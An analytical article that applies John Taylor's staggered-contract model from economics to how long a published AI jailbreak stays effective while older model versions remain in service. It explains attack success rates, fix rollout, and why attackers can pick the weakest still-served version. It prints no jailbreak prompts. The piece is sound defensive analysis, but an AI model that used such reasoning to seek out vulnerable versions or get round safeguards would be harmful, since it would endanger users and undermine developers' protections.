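# Do overlapping model versions keep a published jailbreak working? Taylor's staggered contracts applied to AI safety fixes

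## Jailbreaks, model versions and the places where a fix can be made

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets round its safeguards. Large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually sell several model versions at once, and they promise business customers a minimum period of availability or notice before withdrawing one. Suppose somebody publishes a working jailbreak today. Within a week the developer learns how to stop it and trains its next model to refuse. But the older versions are still on sale, and many customers have built software on them. How long does the jailbreak keep working, and how much of that time is due to the overlap between versions?

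The economist John Taylor built a model of wage setting in which only some labour contracts come up for renewal in any given period. A shock to wages in his model outlasts the longest contract, because people who sign new contracts consider the older ones still in force. AI model versions overlap in time in a similar way. No published work seems to apply Taylor's model to jailbreaks, so applying it here requires new terms for kinds of fix and degrees of exposure.

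### When a jailbreak counts as working

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, define a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to bypass safeguards and obtain output the system would normally refuse to give. Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. In the classification in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the mildest get an answer that the developer had blocked only as a precaution, narrow harmful jailbreaks unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks unlock a wide range of them. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's testing at the UK AI Security Institute, described universal jailbreaks as recipes for consistently getting accurate harmful information out of a model over the many exchanges a serious project would take, so a single toxic reply does not qualify. How long a jailbreak keeps working matters most for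 the universal kind, because every reader can use the same published text for as long as it works on some model version.

The usual measure of a jailbreak's success is the attack success rate, which Maple and colleagues calculate as the number of rule-breaking responses under attack divided by the number of responses evaluated. They gave 264 harmful requests to eight models with downloadable weights, first in plain form and then with known jailbreaks applied. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Because the rate for plain requests was already more than half the rate with jailbreaks, an attack success rate means little without the plain-request rate as a baseline.

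The choice of judge can change the number much more than that. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried one attack on three models and scored the answers in several ways. The attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when the judge was a check for stock refusal phrases, but in only 4 (2.7%) when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final answers merely restated the request. The field has no agreed definition of success that would settle such cases. Maple and colleagues point out that some studies count any answer without an explicit refusal, while others require the answer to fulfil the harmful purpose.

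Then there is the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues count a request as a success if any one of several tries succeeds. If each try has the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

so that a chance of 1% on a single try grows to about 60% over 90 tries. Whether an old jailbreak "still works" on a given version is therefore a matter of degree. Two versions are comparable only under the same judge and the same number of tries, and a version on which the rate has fallen to 1% may still be open to a patient attacker.

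### Versions, aliases and routes to the user

A version is one fixed set of weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds) that the developer serves under its own name. Developers also call it a snapshot, and the name often includes a date, as in gpt-5-2025-08-07, which appears in *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retirements. Anthropic dropped the dates from its names with the Claude 4.6 generation, which led some customers to think, mistakenly, that the shorter names would always refer to the newest model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing name, and releases any update under a new one.

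An alias is a name that the developer can switch from one model version to another. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced the alias chat-latest on 28 May 2026 and moved it to a new snapshot on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. Google has a "latest" alias for each variety of its Gemini models and switches it with every release, after two weeks' notice by email.

Customers on a moving alias automatically get whatever new safety training the latest version has had. Customers who name a fixed version get it when they choose to move, or when the old version is withdrawn. Developers steer serious commercial users towards fixed versions, because a business that has tested its software against one version does not want the behaviour to change overnight. Google advises most production applications to use a specific stable model, and OpenAI recommends models other than chat-latest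 for production. A developer could technically put new weights behind an old name, but doing so would break a commitment to customers. That commitment makes the comparison with wage contracts worth trying.

The same model can reach people by several routes, and who picks the version depends on the route. The developer can replace the model for everybody in its own app, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai. Customers who use the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model, name a version or an alias in each request. Cloud platforms also resell access. Anthropic's models are on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, and OpenAI's arrived on Bedrock on 1 June 2026. Google Cloud has its own aliases for Gemini, which update automatically to the latest stable model. Some developers let anyone download the weights and run the model on their own machines.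 Maple and colleagues note that nobody can patch such models centrally.

### Fixes in the model and fixes around it

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body whose members include the largest developers, sorts safeguards by what they act on. Some change the weights or the training process, while others detect harmful use as it happens or control who may use the model and for what. To study whether a published jailbreak keeps working, it is enough to divide safeguards by whether users must change model version to benefit from them.

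A version-bound fix is one that the developer trains into a model's weights. The developer might collect examples of the published jailbreak and train its next model to refuse them. The Frontier Model Forum describes this practice as a baseline defence that can turn into a cat-and-mouse game. Customers of existing versions do not benefit until they switch to the new model.

A service-level fix is made outside the model's weights. The clearest example is a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. In June 2026, Anthropic trained one to stop a technique that researchers had reported against Claude Fable 5, a model it had temporarily withdrawn after a US government order. This fix did not require a new version of the model. Anthropic says that safety classifiers, which are part of its serving infrastructure, can change while the weights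 under a given model name stay fixed, so even customers who have pinned a version can receive this protection without doing anything. Closing the account of someone who misuses a model is also a service-level measure.

When a developer trains a fix into a new version, the fix protects almost no existing use on the day of release, and its coverage grows only as customers migrate. A service-level fix can cover every version the company operates on the day it goes live. If developers handled all published jailbreaks with service-level fixes, overlapping versions would hardly prolong the time a jailbreak keeps working, and there would be little for Taylor's model to explain.

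Service-level fixes have limited reach in practice. Anthropic presented its new classifier as a safeguard for Fable 5 and did not mention extending it to older models. It had also set the classifiers for Fable 5 to block more requests that were probably harmless than it did for previous models, so the protection around the weights can differ from version to version. Some detectors also depend on the particular weights. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, generally need retraining for each new version, although the Frontier Model Forum adds that this can be fairly quick. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier flagged more benign requests in routine coding work, which gives a developer some reason to apply it sparingly. A classifier on the developer's servers also doesn't cover downloaded weights, and Davies observed that people who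 use those weights can remove the model's guardrails.

### From discovery to protection

Five steps come before users are safe from a jailbreak: discovery, report, fix, rollout and adoption. Any of them can take time.

A developer may learn of a jailbreak late, because the first person to find it may intend to use it. Reporting is often the next obstacle. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that their bounty programmes for the most dangerous weapons-related findings bind participants to secrecy. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address of SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI, and received only an automated response. Both authors campaign for a better system and have been frustrated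 by the present one, so their account is one-sided, but the lack of reporting channels is easy to check. Publishing a jailbreak straight away avoids the reporting step, but attackers then learn of the technique as soon as the developer does. The draft severity scale that Anthropic has proposed for cybersecurity jailbreaks gives a technique that is already public the full score for discoverability.

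Opinions differ on how long it takes to develop a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies can usually produce a fix once they know about the problem. They dispute Google's stated position that such problems need long-term work across disciplines. Anthropic's draft scale allows for jailbreaks with no near-term fix, where the technique exploits some fundamental capability of the model. Even when a fix is possible, the developer alone decides how urgently to pursue it.

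Rollout means putting the finished fix, or the fixed version, on every route, and routes can receive it at different times. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with its new classifier, it gave a date of 1 July 2026 for its own products but promised only that access on the three cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible.

The last step, adoption, applies only to fixes tied to a model version. Customers on pinned versions may not switch until retirement forces them to, which can be many months away, although OpenAI reserves the right to retire a model faster if safety requires it.

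Taylor's mechanism can operate only towards the end of this chain, when old and new versions are in service at the same time. If a jailbreak works for eight months but nobody reads the report for the first seven, overlapping versions account for one month at most. Measuring only the total time from publication to protection will wrongly attribute the earlier delays to the overlap.

### Two measures of exposure

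Even with the timing settled, "the jailbreak still works" can mean two different things. Average exposure is the share of model use on which a published jailbreak still works. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for each version's share of use, and let w be 1 for a version on which the jailbreak works and 0 for one on which it fails. Then

average exposure = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ

Weakest-version exposure is the largest w among the versions an attacker can reach, so it equals 1 as long as any of them remains vulnerable. With good retest data, attack success rates can replace the ones and zeros, and both definitions still apply.

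In a hypothetical case, a developer has four model versions in service, each with a quarter of the use, and a jailbreak works on all of them. Every few months the developer replaces the oldest version with one that resists the jailbreak, and the new version takes over the old one's share.

| Vulnerable versions replaced | Average exposure | Weakest-version exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
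| 1 | 75% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 25% | 1 |
| 4 | 0% | 0 |

Average exposure falls in steps, while weakest-version exposure stays the same until the last vulnerable version is gone. A service-level fix across all four versions would bring both to zero at once. If the fix missed one version with 2% of the use, average exposure would be 0.02 and weakest-version exposure would still be 1.

The right measure depends on the attacker's choices. Someone trying to misuse a shop's customer-service chatbot is stuck with the version the shop picked, and over many such attackers the average describes the danger reasonably well. Someone with an API account can try each version and use the easiest to break. Davies described two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, and needed more than seven hours for the second. He did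 not name the models or say whether they came from the same developer, but an attacker with access to both could have chosen the ten-minute job. In the tests behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, whose subtitle calls frontier AI only as safe as its weakest model, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak ranged from $58 to an estimated $14,000 or more across the industry. The same reasoning applies within one company's catalogue, where an attacker needs only one weak version, even an old one that few customers still use.

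## Theory: Taylor's model of overlapping contracts

Average exposure is taken across model versions of different ages, much as the wage level in Taylor's model is an average across contracts that began at different dates.

### The puzzle of slow recovery

In the 1970s, economists began to build models with rational expectations, the assumption that people forecast as well as the available information allows and so don't repeat the same mistake year after year. This took away the usual explanation for sluggish wages and prices. In older models, expectations of inflation adjusted only gradually, or prices closed a fixed fraction of any gap each period for no stated reason. People who forecast rationally should allow for a shock the next time they negotiate. Most American wages seemed to come up for adjustment about once a year, yet unemployment took several years to return to normal after a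 shock.

Several economists first tried to solve this problem by having firms fix wages or prices in advance. Taylor built one such model with Edmund Phelps in 1977. In these models, firms set the wage or price for each future period at the level they expected to balance supply and demand in that period. A surprise therefore stopped having an effect once the wages or prices set before it had expired. Taylor (2016) recalls in *The Staying Power of Staggered Wage and Price Setting Models in Macroeconomics* that such models "could not come close" to the persistence in real data. They also misdescribed how firms behave. A firm usually keeps a wage fixed for about a year, and different firms change their wages at different times of the year. Taylor included both facts in the staggered contract model, which he published in two papers in 1979 and 1980.

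The model has two key assumptions, which Buiter and Jewitt (1980) quote from Taylor in *Staggered Wage Setting Without Money Illusion*. First, wage decisions are staggered, meaning that different firms make them at different times. Second, when firms and unions set a wage, they look at the wages that will be in force at other firms during their own contract. The contract need not be written, and can simply be a wage that an employer reviews every spring and otherwise leaves unchanged.

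The evidence for staggering is now good. Taylor had little beyond informal observation when he wrote the original papers, but he has since reviewed a large body of data on individual firms and workers. In a survey of 17,000 European firms, about 60% changed wages once a year and another 26% less often, and wages lasted about 15 months on average. French firms tend to change wages more often in the first quarter, but at least 20% of wages changed in every quarter of the study. Among American hourly workers, the chance of a wage change peaks sharply twelve months after the last one. These studies record when wages change but provide much less evidence about whose wages the negotiators had in mind. The long persistence in the model depends on negotiators considering other workers' wages. The evidence for this is weaker, because Taylor's review relies mainly on the informal observation that employers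 consider prevailing wages in the market.

### The contract equation

Divide time into periods, such as quarters. Every contract lasts N periods, and a fraction 1/N of workers get a new one in each period. Let xₜ be the wage in the contracts that begin in period t, as a percentage deviation from its normal level. (Taylor works with logarithms, which for small deviations comes to nearly the same thing.) The contract equation is

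xₜ = Σ bₛ(xₜ₋ₛ + Exₜ₊ₛ) + (γ/N) Σ Eyₜ₊ₛ + εₜ

where s runs from 1 to N − 1 in the first sum and from 0 to N − 1 in the second. E marks an expectation that people form on the information they had in the period before t. The new wage therefore depends on past contract wages, on expected future contract wages, and on y, the excess demand in the economy, which Taylor measures by how far output is above its normal level. The number γ (gamma) is the sensitivity of wages to demand. The last term, εₜ, is a shock: whatever part of the settlement the rest of the equation leaves unexplained, such as an unusually successful strike.

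The weights on other contracts are

bₛ = (N − s) / (N(N − 1))

and they come from counting periods of overlap. Take a one-year contract that begins in January, in an economy where some contracts begin every quarter. A contract from the previous October runs until the end of September, so it overlaps with the new one for three quarters. A contract from July overlaps for two quarters and one from April for a single quarter. The same count applies to contracts that will begin next April, July and October, which overlap for three, two and one. That makes twelve quarters of overlap in all, and the weights are 3/12, 2/12 and 1/12 on each side. They fall in a straight line because each further quarter between two starting dates takes away exactly one quarter of overlap. Past contracts together get half of the total weight and future contracts get the other half. If negotiators discounted the future,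 the weights on later contracts would fall faster, and if they forgot the past, so would the weights on earlier ones. Taylor left out both effects.

Without the demand term, each new wage would be an average of the wages set in the contracts before and after it, plus a shock. If both of those were 10% above normal, the new wage would be too, and nobody would have a reason to be the first to settle for less. Expected weakness in the labour market gives them a reason, and it is the only thing in the model that brings wages back to normal after a shock. γ determines how strong this effect is.

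The equation also simplifies by putting the whole wage increase at the start of a contract, whereas long union contracts often schedule further increases for later years. In the equation, negotiators compare wages in money terms and ignore what the money will buy, which Buiter and Jewitt regarded as a form of money illusion. Buiter and Jewitt rebuilt the model with real wages and found that wages depended on contracts from even further back and that monetary policy could still affect how much output varied.

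### Prices, demand and policy

Two more equations complete the model. Firms set prices as a fixed markup over wages, so the price level, again as a deviation from normal, is the average of all the contract wages in force:

pₜ = (xₜ + xₜ₋₁ + … + xₜ₋ₙ₊₁) / N

Here the small n in the last subscript stands for the contract length N. Output depends on how much money there is relative to the price level, and the central bank decides how far to let the money supply follow when prices rise. If the bank raises the money supply by a fraction g of any rise in prices, then, apart from random changes in demand,

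yₜ = −βpₜ, with β = 1 − g

Economists call a policy with a low β (beta) accommodative. At β = 0, the money supply rises in full proportion to prices, and output doesn't change. At β = 1, the bank holds the money supply fixed, and a price level 1% above normal lowers output to 1% below normal. Taylor's numerical example uses β = 0.5, so output falls by half a percent for each percent the price level is above normal.

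### Solving the two-period case

With contracts of two periods, half of all workers get a new wage each period. There is one neighbouring contract on each side, and each has a weight of one half:

xₜ = ½(xₜ₋₁ + Exₜ₊₁) + (γ/2)(Eyₜ + Eyₜ₊₁) + εₜ

The price level is pₜ = ½(xₜ + xₜ₋₁). The policy rule then gives expected demand in the two periods of the contract:

Eyₜ = −(β/2)(Exₜ + xₜ₋₁)

Eyₜ₊₁ = −(β/2)(Exₜ₊₁ + Exₜ)

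Now substitute these into the contract equation and ask what people expected before period t, when the best forecast of the shock was zero. Collecting the terms in Exₜ on the left gives

(1 + βγ/2) Exₜ = ½(1 − βγ/2)(xₜ₋₁ + Exₜ₊₁)

or, more compactly,

xₜ₋₁ + Exₜ₊₁ = 2c·Exₜ, where c = (1 + βγ/2) / (1 − βγ/2)

The equation still contains an expectation about the next contract, which will itself depend on this one. Rational expectations gets round the circle: look for a rule of behaviour that comes true, shocks apart, if everybody expects it. Suppose people expect each new contract to keep a fixed fraction α (alpha) of the previous contract's deviation. Then Exₜ = αxₜ₋₁ and Exₜ₊₁ = α²xₜ₋₁. Putting these in and dividing by xₜ₋₁ leaves a quadratic equation:

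α² − 2cα + 1 = 0, so α = c ± √(c² − 1)

The two solutions multiply to 1. For any βγ between 0 and 2, one of them is therefore below 1 and the other above it. The larger would make every deviation grow without limit, so Taylor imposed stability and kept the smaller:

α = c − √(c² − 1)

Actual contract wages follow xₜ = αxₜ₋₁ + εₜ, and averaging two neighbouring contracts gives the price level:

pₜ = αpₜ₋₁ + ½(εₜ + εₜ₋₁)

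For β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, βγ is 0.1, so c = 1.05/0.95, or about 1.105, and α is about 0.63. Each new contract keeps nearly two thirds of the previous one's deviation, although everyone forecasts correctly and no contract lasts longer than two periods.

### A 10 percent shock to one contract

Taylor illustrated the solution with a single shock. Everything starts at its normal level, the contracts that begin in period 1 are 10% too high, and no other shock follows. The table shows percentage deviations from normal.

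| Period | New contract wage | Price level | Output | Price level if contracts had no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 | −2.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.2 | −4.1 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 5.2 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 3.3 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.7 | 0 |

In period 1, half the workers have the high wage and the other half are still on old contracts at the normal wage, so the price level is 5% above normal. The other half negotiate in period 2. They know that the 10% contracts will last another period and that demand is weak, so they settle at 6.3% above normal, which raises the price level to 8.2% above normal. By period 3, the contracts that received the shock have expired. Prices are still 5.2% above normal, slightly higher than when the shock arrived, because the workers now renegotiating compare themselves with colleagues on 6.3%.

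The last column shows what would happen if negotiators ignored other people's wages. The 10% contracts would raise the price level until they expired and then have no further effect. The column's figures are a close approximation. Buiter and Jewitt worked out the case in which negotiators ignore other wages but still respond to demand, and found a coefficient of −0.024 on the previous contract instead of 0.635. The contracts of period 2 would then be about 0.2% below normal, and the price level would be 5, 4.9 and −0.1 in successive periods.

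Comparing the two price columns separates two effects of overlapping contracts. The run of 5, 5, 0 is the overhang, the part of the disturbance that remains only because a contract from the time of the shock is still in force. It lasts as long as that contract. Everything above that run is due to what Taylor called the contract multiplier: people who sign after the shock pass part of it on, because they take contracts already running into account when they set their wages. Taylor named it by analogy with the Keynesian multiplier, in which extra spending becomes somebody's income and leads to more spending. The contract multiplier makes the disturbance last longer and also makes it larger while the original contract is still running, as in period 2, where the figure is 8.2.

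Added up over all periods, the excess in the price level is 10/(1 − α), or about 27 percentage points. Without any link between contracts, it would be 10. The overhang therefore accounts for a little over a third of the total, and in this two-period model its share is always about 1 − α. When α is close to 1, nearly all of the disturbance comes from the way people set new contracts.

The multiplier needs both of Taylor's assumptions, that contracts are staggered and that negotiators take other contracts into account. If every contract began and ended on the same day, negotiators would have no older contract to compare with, and the effect of a shock would end when the contracts did. If contracts were staggered but negotiators ignored one another, only the overhang would be left. Huang and Liu (1999), in *Staggered Contracts and Business Cycle Persistence*, quote Taylor's explanation that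 "each contract is written relative to other contracts". They also show, in a two-period version of the model, that a change in the money supply can start the process. When the central bank permanently raises the money supply, output rises at once and then keeps a fixed fraction of the remaining gain each period, so some of the gain is still there after everybody has had a chance to adjust.

Taylor used "overhang" slightly differently. In the abstract of his 1980 paper, he divided the effect of past wages on new ones into inertia, "due to the overhang of outstanding contracts", and a part due purely to expectations. In the two-period example, the inertia is the weight of 0.5 that the contract equation puts on the previous contract. The other 0.13 or so of α arises because a high wage in the last contract leads people to expect a high wage in the next one. Both parts describe how people set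 new contracts, so both belong to the multiplier in the split between 5, 5, 0 and the rest.

### How policy changes the persistence

For two-period contracts, the formula for α simplifies to

α = (1 − √(βγ/2)) / (1 + √(βγ/2))

so persistence depends only on the product of the central bank's policy and the sensitivity of wages to demand. Buiter and Jewitt tabulate the values:

| βγ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
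|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | 0.635 | 0.519 | 0.442 | 0.333 | 0.172 | 0 |

If the bank accommodates fully, β is zero and α is 1. Demand never weakens, nobody has a reason to settle below their neighbours, and the 10% shock moves the price level to 5% and then 10% above normal, where it stays. If the bank instead holds the money supply fixed, β is 1. With γ still at 0.2, the price level is then 5%, 7.6%, 3.9% and 2.0% above normal in successive periods. Prices return to normal sooner than in Taylor's example, but the output losses, added up over all periods, are larger, at about 21% of one period's normal output compared with about 14% at β = 0.5.

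A central bank in this model thus has to choose between steadier prices and steadier output. In Taylor's calculations, a higher γ let output vary less for the same variability of prices, because wages then respond more to a given weakness in demand.

Much of policy's effect comes through expectations. People who sign a contract today know that a strict central bank will keep demand weak for as long as prices are too high. They also expect the next group of workers to settle for less as a result. For both reasons, they accept a lower wage now, before most of the weakness in demand has occurred. At βγ = 0.3, α is already below 0.5, the weight that the contract equation puts on the previous wage, so the expectations part is negative and pulls wages back towards normal. This works only if people believe in the policy. Taylor allowed for a transition after a bank announces a new rule, during which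 the economy behaves partly as if the old rule still applied.

α depends on policy, so it isn't a fixed property of wage contracts. An economist who estimated it at 0.63 under one central bank and reused that value under a stricter one would predict too much persistence. Robert Lucas had made this point about economic models in general a few years earlier.

Wage data alone can also mislead an economist about the cause of persistence. In the model, only demand brings wages back to normal. Yet if an economist regressed new contract wages on past contract wages and the unemployment rate, the estimated coefficient on unemployment would be zero, given enough data, because the coefficients on past wages already contain the whole influence of expected demand. The economist could easily conclude that demand has no influence on wages. Taylor concluded that demand might affect inflation more than simple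 estimates suggested.

### Longer contracts and American unemployment

The same method works for contracts of any length N, with a new wage depending on the previous N − 1 contract wages. For three-period contracts at βγ = 0.1, Buiter and Jewitt give coefficients of 0.464 on the last contract and 0.188 on the one before it. For the values of βγ that Taylor tabulated, the coefficients are all positive and fall quickly at first, then more slowly, while the weights in the contract equation fall linearly.

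Taylor compared the model with quarterly unemployment among American men aged 20 and over from 1954 to 1976. He left out other workers so that changes in the make-up of the labour force would not distort the result. He fitted a statistical equation to the unemployment rate and used it to work out how the effect of a typical shock develops over time. He then compared this with the path of output in the model for contracts of two, three and four quarters, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 as before. The figures below follow from his equations, with each path scaled so that the effect in the quarter of the shock equals 1.

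| Quarters after the shock | Two-quarter contracts | Three-quarter contracts | Four-quarter contracts | US unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In all four columns the effect grows before it shrinks. The model produces this hump because a shock enters through one group of contracts and spreads to others as they come up for renewal. With two-quarter contracts the effect fades much too fast and is 0.4 after a year, compared with 1.3 in the data. Taylor judged the three-quarter and four-quarter results to be quite similar to the data. The four-quarter column is closer at longer horizons. It nearly matches unemployment after one year and matches it after two, though its peak is higher and comes a quarter later. One-year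 contracts were thus enough to reproduce unemployment that lasted well beyond a year, with no other source of persistence in the model.

Taylor assumed the values of β and γ in this comparison rather than estimating them. A larger product of the two would have kept the hump but shortened the persistence, so the comparison shows only that one-year contracts could have produced the observed pattern. Contracts in a real economy also vary in length. When Taylor estimated the mix for the United States from aggregate wage data, contracts lasting three quarters were the most common, covering 24% of workers. About 7% had contracts lasting one quarter, and 2% had contracts lasting eight quarters.

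The multiplier is the more contested part of the theory. It depends on how closely people who set new wages or prices follow the old ones. Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan later argued in *Sticky Price Models of the Business Cycle* that profit-maximizing firms would not follow old prices closely enough to produce the multiplier.

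## Theory: economists' objections to the persistence result

In *Sticky Price Models of the Business Cycle*, Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan asked whether firms would have any reason to follow one another's prices as closely as Taylor's multiplier requires. They built a model economy in which firms maximise profit, households decide how much to work, and staggered prices stay fixed for a short time. When they changed the money supply, staggering alone did not produce lasting movements in output under a wide range of assumptions. For the effect to last, firms would have had to make only small price changes even when free to make large ones.

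Bils, Klenow and Malin (2009), in *Reset Price Inflation and the Impact of Monetary Policy Shocks*, measure the contract multiplier as how long a shock affects output divided by how long a typical price lasts. American consumer prices change every seven or eight months, and estimates put the effects of monetary shocks at about thirty months, so the ratio in the data is about four. They put the ratio in Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan's models at about one, which means a shock affects output for only about as long as a typical price lasts.

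### Why a firm might overshoot

Koenig (1999), in *Is There a Persistence Problem?*, explains the result with a simpler model. If the money supply unexpectedly rises by 1% while most prices are still fixed, people buy 1% more goods, and firms need 1% more labour to make them. On Koenig's figures, the real wage then rises by 4.5%. Households require 4% more to do the extra work, and another 0.5% because feeling richer makes them less keen to work. Firms set prices as a markup over wages, so a firm that can reset its price raises it by much more than the 1% that will eventually be needed.

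In general, a firm that is free to reset wants the price

p + ω(p* − p)

where p is the current average price, p* is the level that prices will reach in the end, and ω (omega) is 4.5 in Koenig's example. If ω is below 1, the firm goes only part of the way to p* because it doesn't want to stray far from its competitors. If ω is above 1, it overshoots.

Koenig lets each firm plan a whole path of prices in advance, so adjustment is complete once every firm has had a turn to reset. The average price completes half of its adjustment after a fraction 1/(1 + ω) of the contract length, which is 0.8 for ω = 0.25 but only 0.18 for ω = 4.5. If all firms reset on the same day and the shock came at a random time, half of the adjustment would take half the contract length on average. So when ω is 4.5, prices adjust faster if firms reset at staggered times than if they all reset together.

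If each price instead has to stay constant for two periods, Taylor's solution for a fixed money supply applies, with ω in place of half his γ. The fraction of an output gain that survives each period is then

a = (1 − √ω) / (1 + √ω)

Taylor's γ of 0.2 corresponds to ω = 0.1. At ω = 4.5, a is −0.36, so a permanent 1% rise in the money supply puts output 0.32% above normal in the first period and about 0.12% below normal in the next. Output falls below normal because the firms that reset first have raised their prices too far.

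Much of the dispute is therefore about the size of one number. *Persistence and Nominal Inertia in a Generalized Taylor Economy* (Dixon and Kara, 2004) reports that Taylor's estimates for the United States put it between 0.05 and 0.1, while Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan derived a value above 1 from households' and firms' incentives. Estimates of how readily people work more for higher pay support the larger value. But Koenig notes that models with overshooting also predict that inflation caused by new money always begins with a jump in wages, which reduces profits until prices catch up. He thinks this contradicts the facts and suggests that the models leave out something important about real economies.

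### Replies that begin with wages

In Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan's model, wages can change at any time. Taylor's original contracts set wages, and Huang and Liu showed that staggering wages rather than prices changes the result. In their model, groups of workers with different skills set their wages at different dates. After an increase in the money supply, a group that raises its wage far above the others loses work to them, so it settles for a smaller rise. ω is then always below 1, whereas in their matching model with staggered prices it is always above 1. With staggered wages, about 30% of the initial effect on output remains at the end of the initial contract period, or up to 40% for other plausible parameter values. The effect lasts longer when employers can more easily replace one kind of labour with another.

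Erceg (1997), in *Nominal Wage Rigidities and the Propagation of Monetary Disturbances*, combined staggered wages with staggered prices. In his model, each household fixes its wage for four quarters, and one-fourth of households reset theirs each quarter. How long the effect on output lasts depends on whether firms can rent machines and buildings from each other. If they can, extra demand raises the rent every firm pays, so they all want higher prices and the multiplier is modest. If each firm must use its own, a firm that raises its price sells less and no longer strains its capacity. Its costs fall, so it chooses a smaller increase. In this case, about half of the initial effect on output remains after every firm has had a chance to reset its price.

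Erceg's result also requires people's demand for money to rise strongly with their income. When he tied money demand to consumption instead and let firms build up capital, persistence became very weak, and output could swing back and forth. His model therefore shows that staggered contracts can produce a multiplier, but not that real economies have one of that size.

Kim (2003), in *Contract Multiplier Revisited*, calls the extra persistence in Erceg's model modest. Kim gets more persistence from a different form of wage and price stickiness, in which a random choice determines who may reset in each period. Output first rises further and then declines slowly, much as in the data. Kim finds that sticky wages contribute more than sticky prices because wages largely determine firms' costs.

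Other economists questioned the test. Taylor reports that Michael Woodford thought Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan had expected the multiplier to explain too much of the persistence in real data, since part of it comes from other slow-moving influences on the economy. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans objected that a contract length of one quarter was too short, and argued that the multiplier works well enough with lengths closer to those in the surveys.

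### Inertia in inflation itself

Jeffrey Fuhrer and George Moore had already raised a separate objection in 1995. In Taylor's model the price level adjusts slowly, but inflation, the rate at which prices change, can still move quickly. Guerrieri (2002), in *The Inflation Persistence of Staggered Contracts*, sets out the difference for two-period contracts. Leaving aside demand and random errors, Taylor's contracts imply

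πₜ = Eπₜ₊₁

where π is inflation and E again marks an expectation. Fuhrer and Moore used Buiter and Jewitt's version of the model, in which workers compare real wages. Under these relative contracts, inflation follows

πₜ = ½(πₜ₋₁ + Eπₜ₊₁)

Past inflation now has half the weight. Even if everyone believes a central bank's promise to end inflation, last period's inflation keeps this period's inflation high.

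Fuhrer and Moore found that relative contracts could reproduce the persistence of American inflation between 1965 and 1993, but Taylor's contracts could not. Guerrieri repeated the test with revised data up to 2001 and found that both could, whether his sample began in 1960, 1965 or 1980. Taylor's contracts were still poor at matching how inflation and output move together. The case for relative contracts is therefore weaker than it first looked, and Taylor also finds the argument that people bargain this way weak.

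### Fixed lengths and random resets

The random resets in Kim's model come from Guillermo Calvo, who was Taylor's colleague at Columbia University. After seeing Taylor's estimates of how American contract lengths varied, Calvo suggested simplifying the model by giving every contract the same chance h of a reset in each period, regardless of its age. Economists call the imaginary figure who picks which firms get a reset the Calvo fairy.

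With Taylor's fixed contract length N, the share of contracts that predate a shock is (N − t)/N after t periods, which reaches zero after N periods. With Calvo's rule, the share is (1 − h)ᵗ, which never reaches zero. At h = 0.25 per quarter, 32% of the old contracts remain after a year and 10% after two years. As Erceg pointed out, a modeller who uses Calvo's rule therefore gets a long overhang by assumption.

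Calvo's rule also removes the swings in output that overshooting causes in Taylor's model. If people don't discount the future, the fraction λ (lambda) of the output effect that survives each period is the solution below 1 of

λ + 1/λ = 2 + h²ω/(1 − h)

This solution is always positive. Even at ω = 4.5, a reset chance of one half gives λ = 0.25, so output returns to normal smoothly but quickly. Kim concluded that Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan had conflated the swings in output with a lack of persistence. The swings come from the fixed timetable for prices, and a model without them can still lack persistence.

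Calvo contracts gained a reputation for being more persistent than Taylor contracts of the same average length. Dixon and Kara (2006), in *How to Compare Taylor and Calvo Contracts*, found that much of the difference arose because economists had measured average length differently for the two types. They had used the average age of the contracts in force, 1/h, for Calvo contracts and the completed length, from start to end, for Taylor contracts.

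The completed length for Calvo contracts is easy to work out. Pick a firm at random today. Counting today, its price has been in force for 1/h periods on average and will remain for another 1/h, again counting today. Subtract one so that today counts only once, and the average completed length is

2/h − 1 = (2 − h)/h

In a Calvo economy with h = 0.25, the average contract age is four quarters but the average completed length is seven. A newly set price lasts only four quarters on average, but the average across firms is higher because longer contracts are more likely to be in force at any given time. Comparing this economy with one of four-quarter Taylor contracts therefore gives the Calvo economy a large advantage, because its contracts are longer on average. To match a Taylor length of N, h should be 2/(N + 1), which is 0.4 for four-period contracts and two thirds for two-period contracts.

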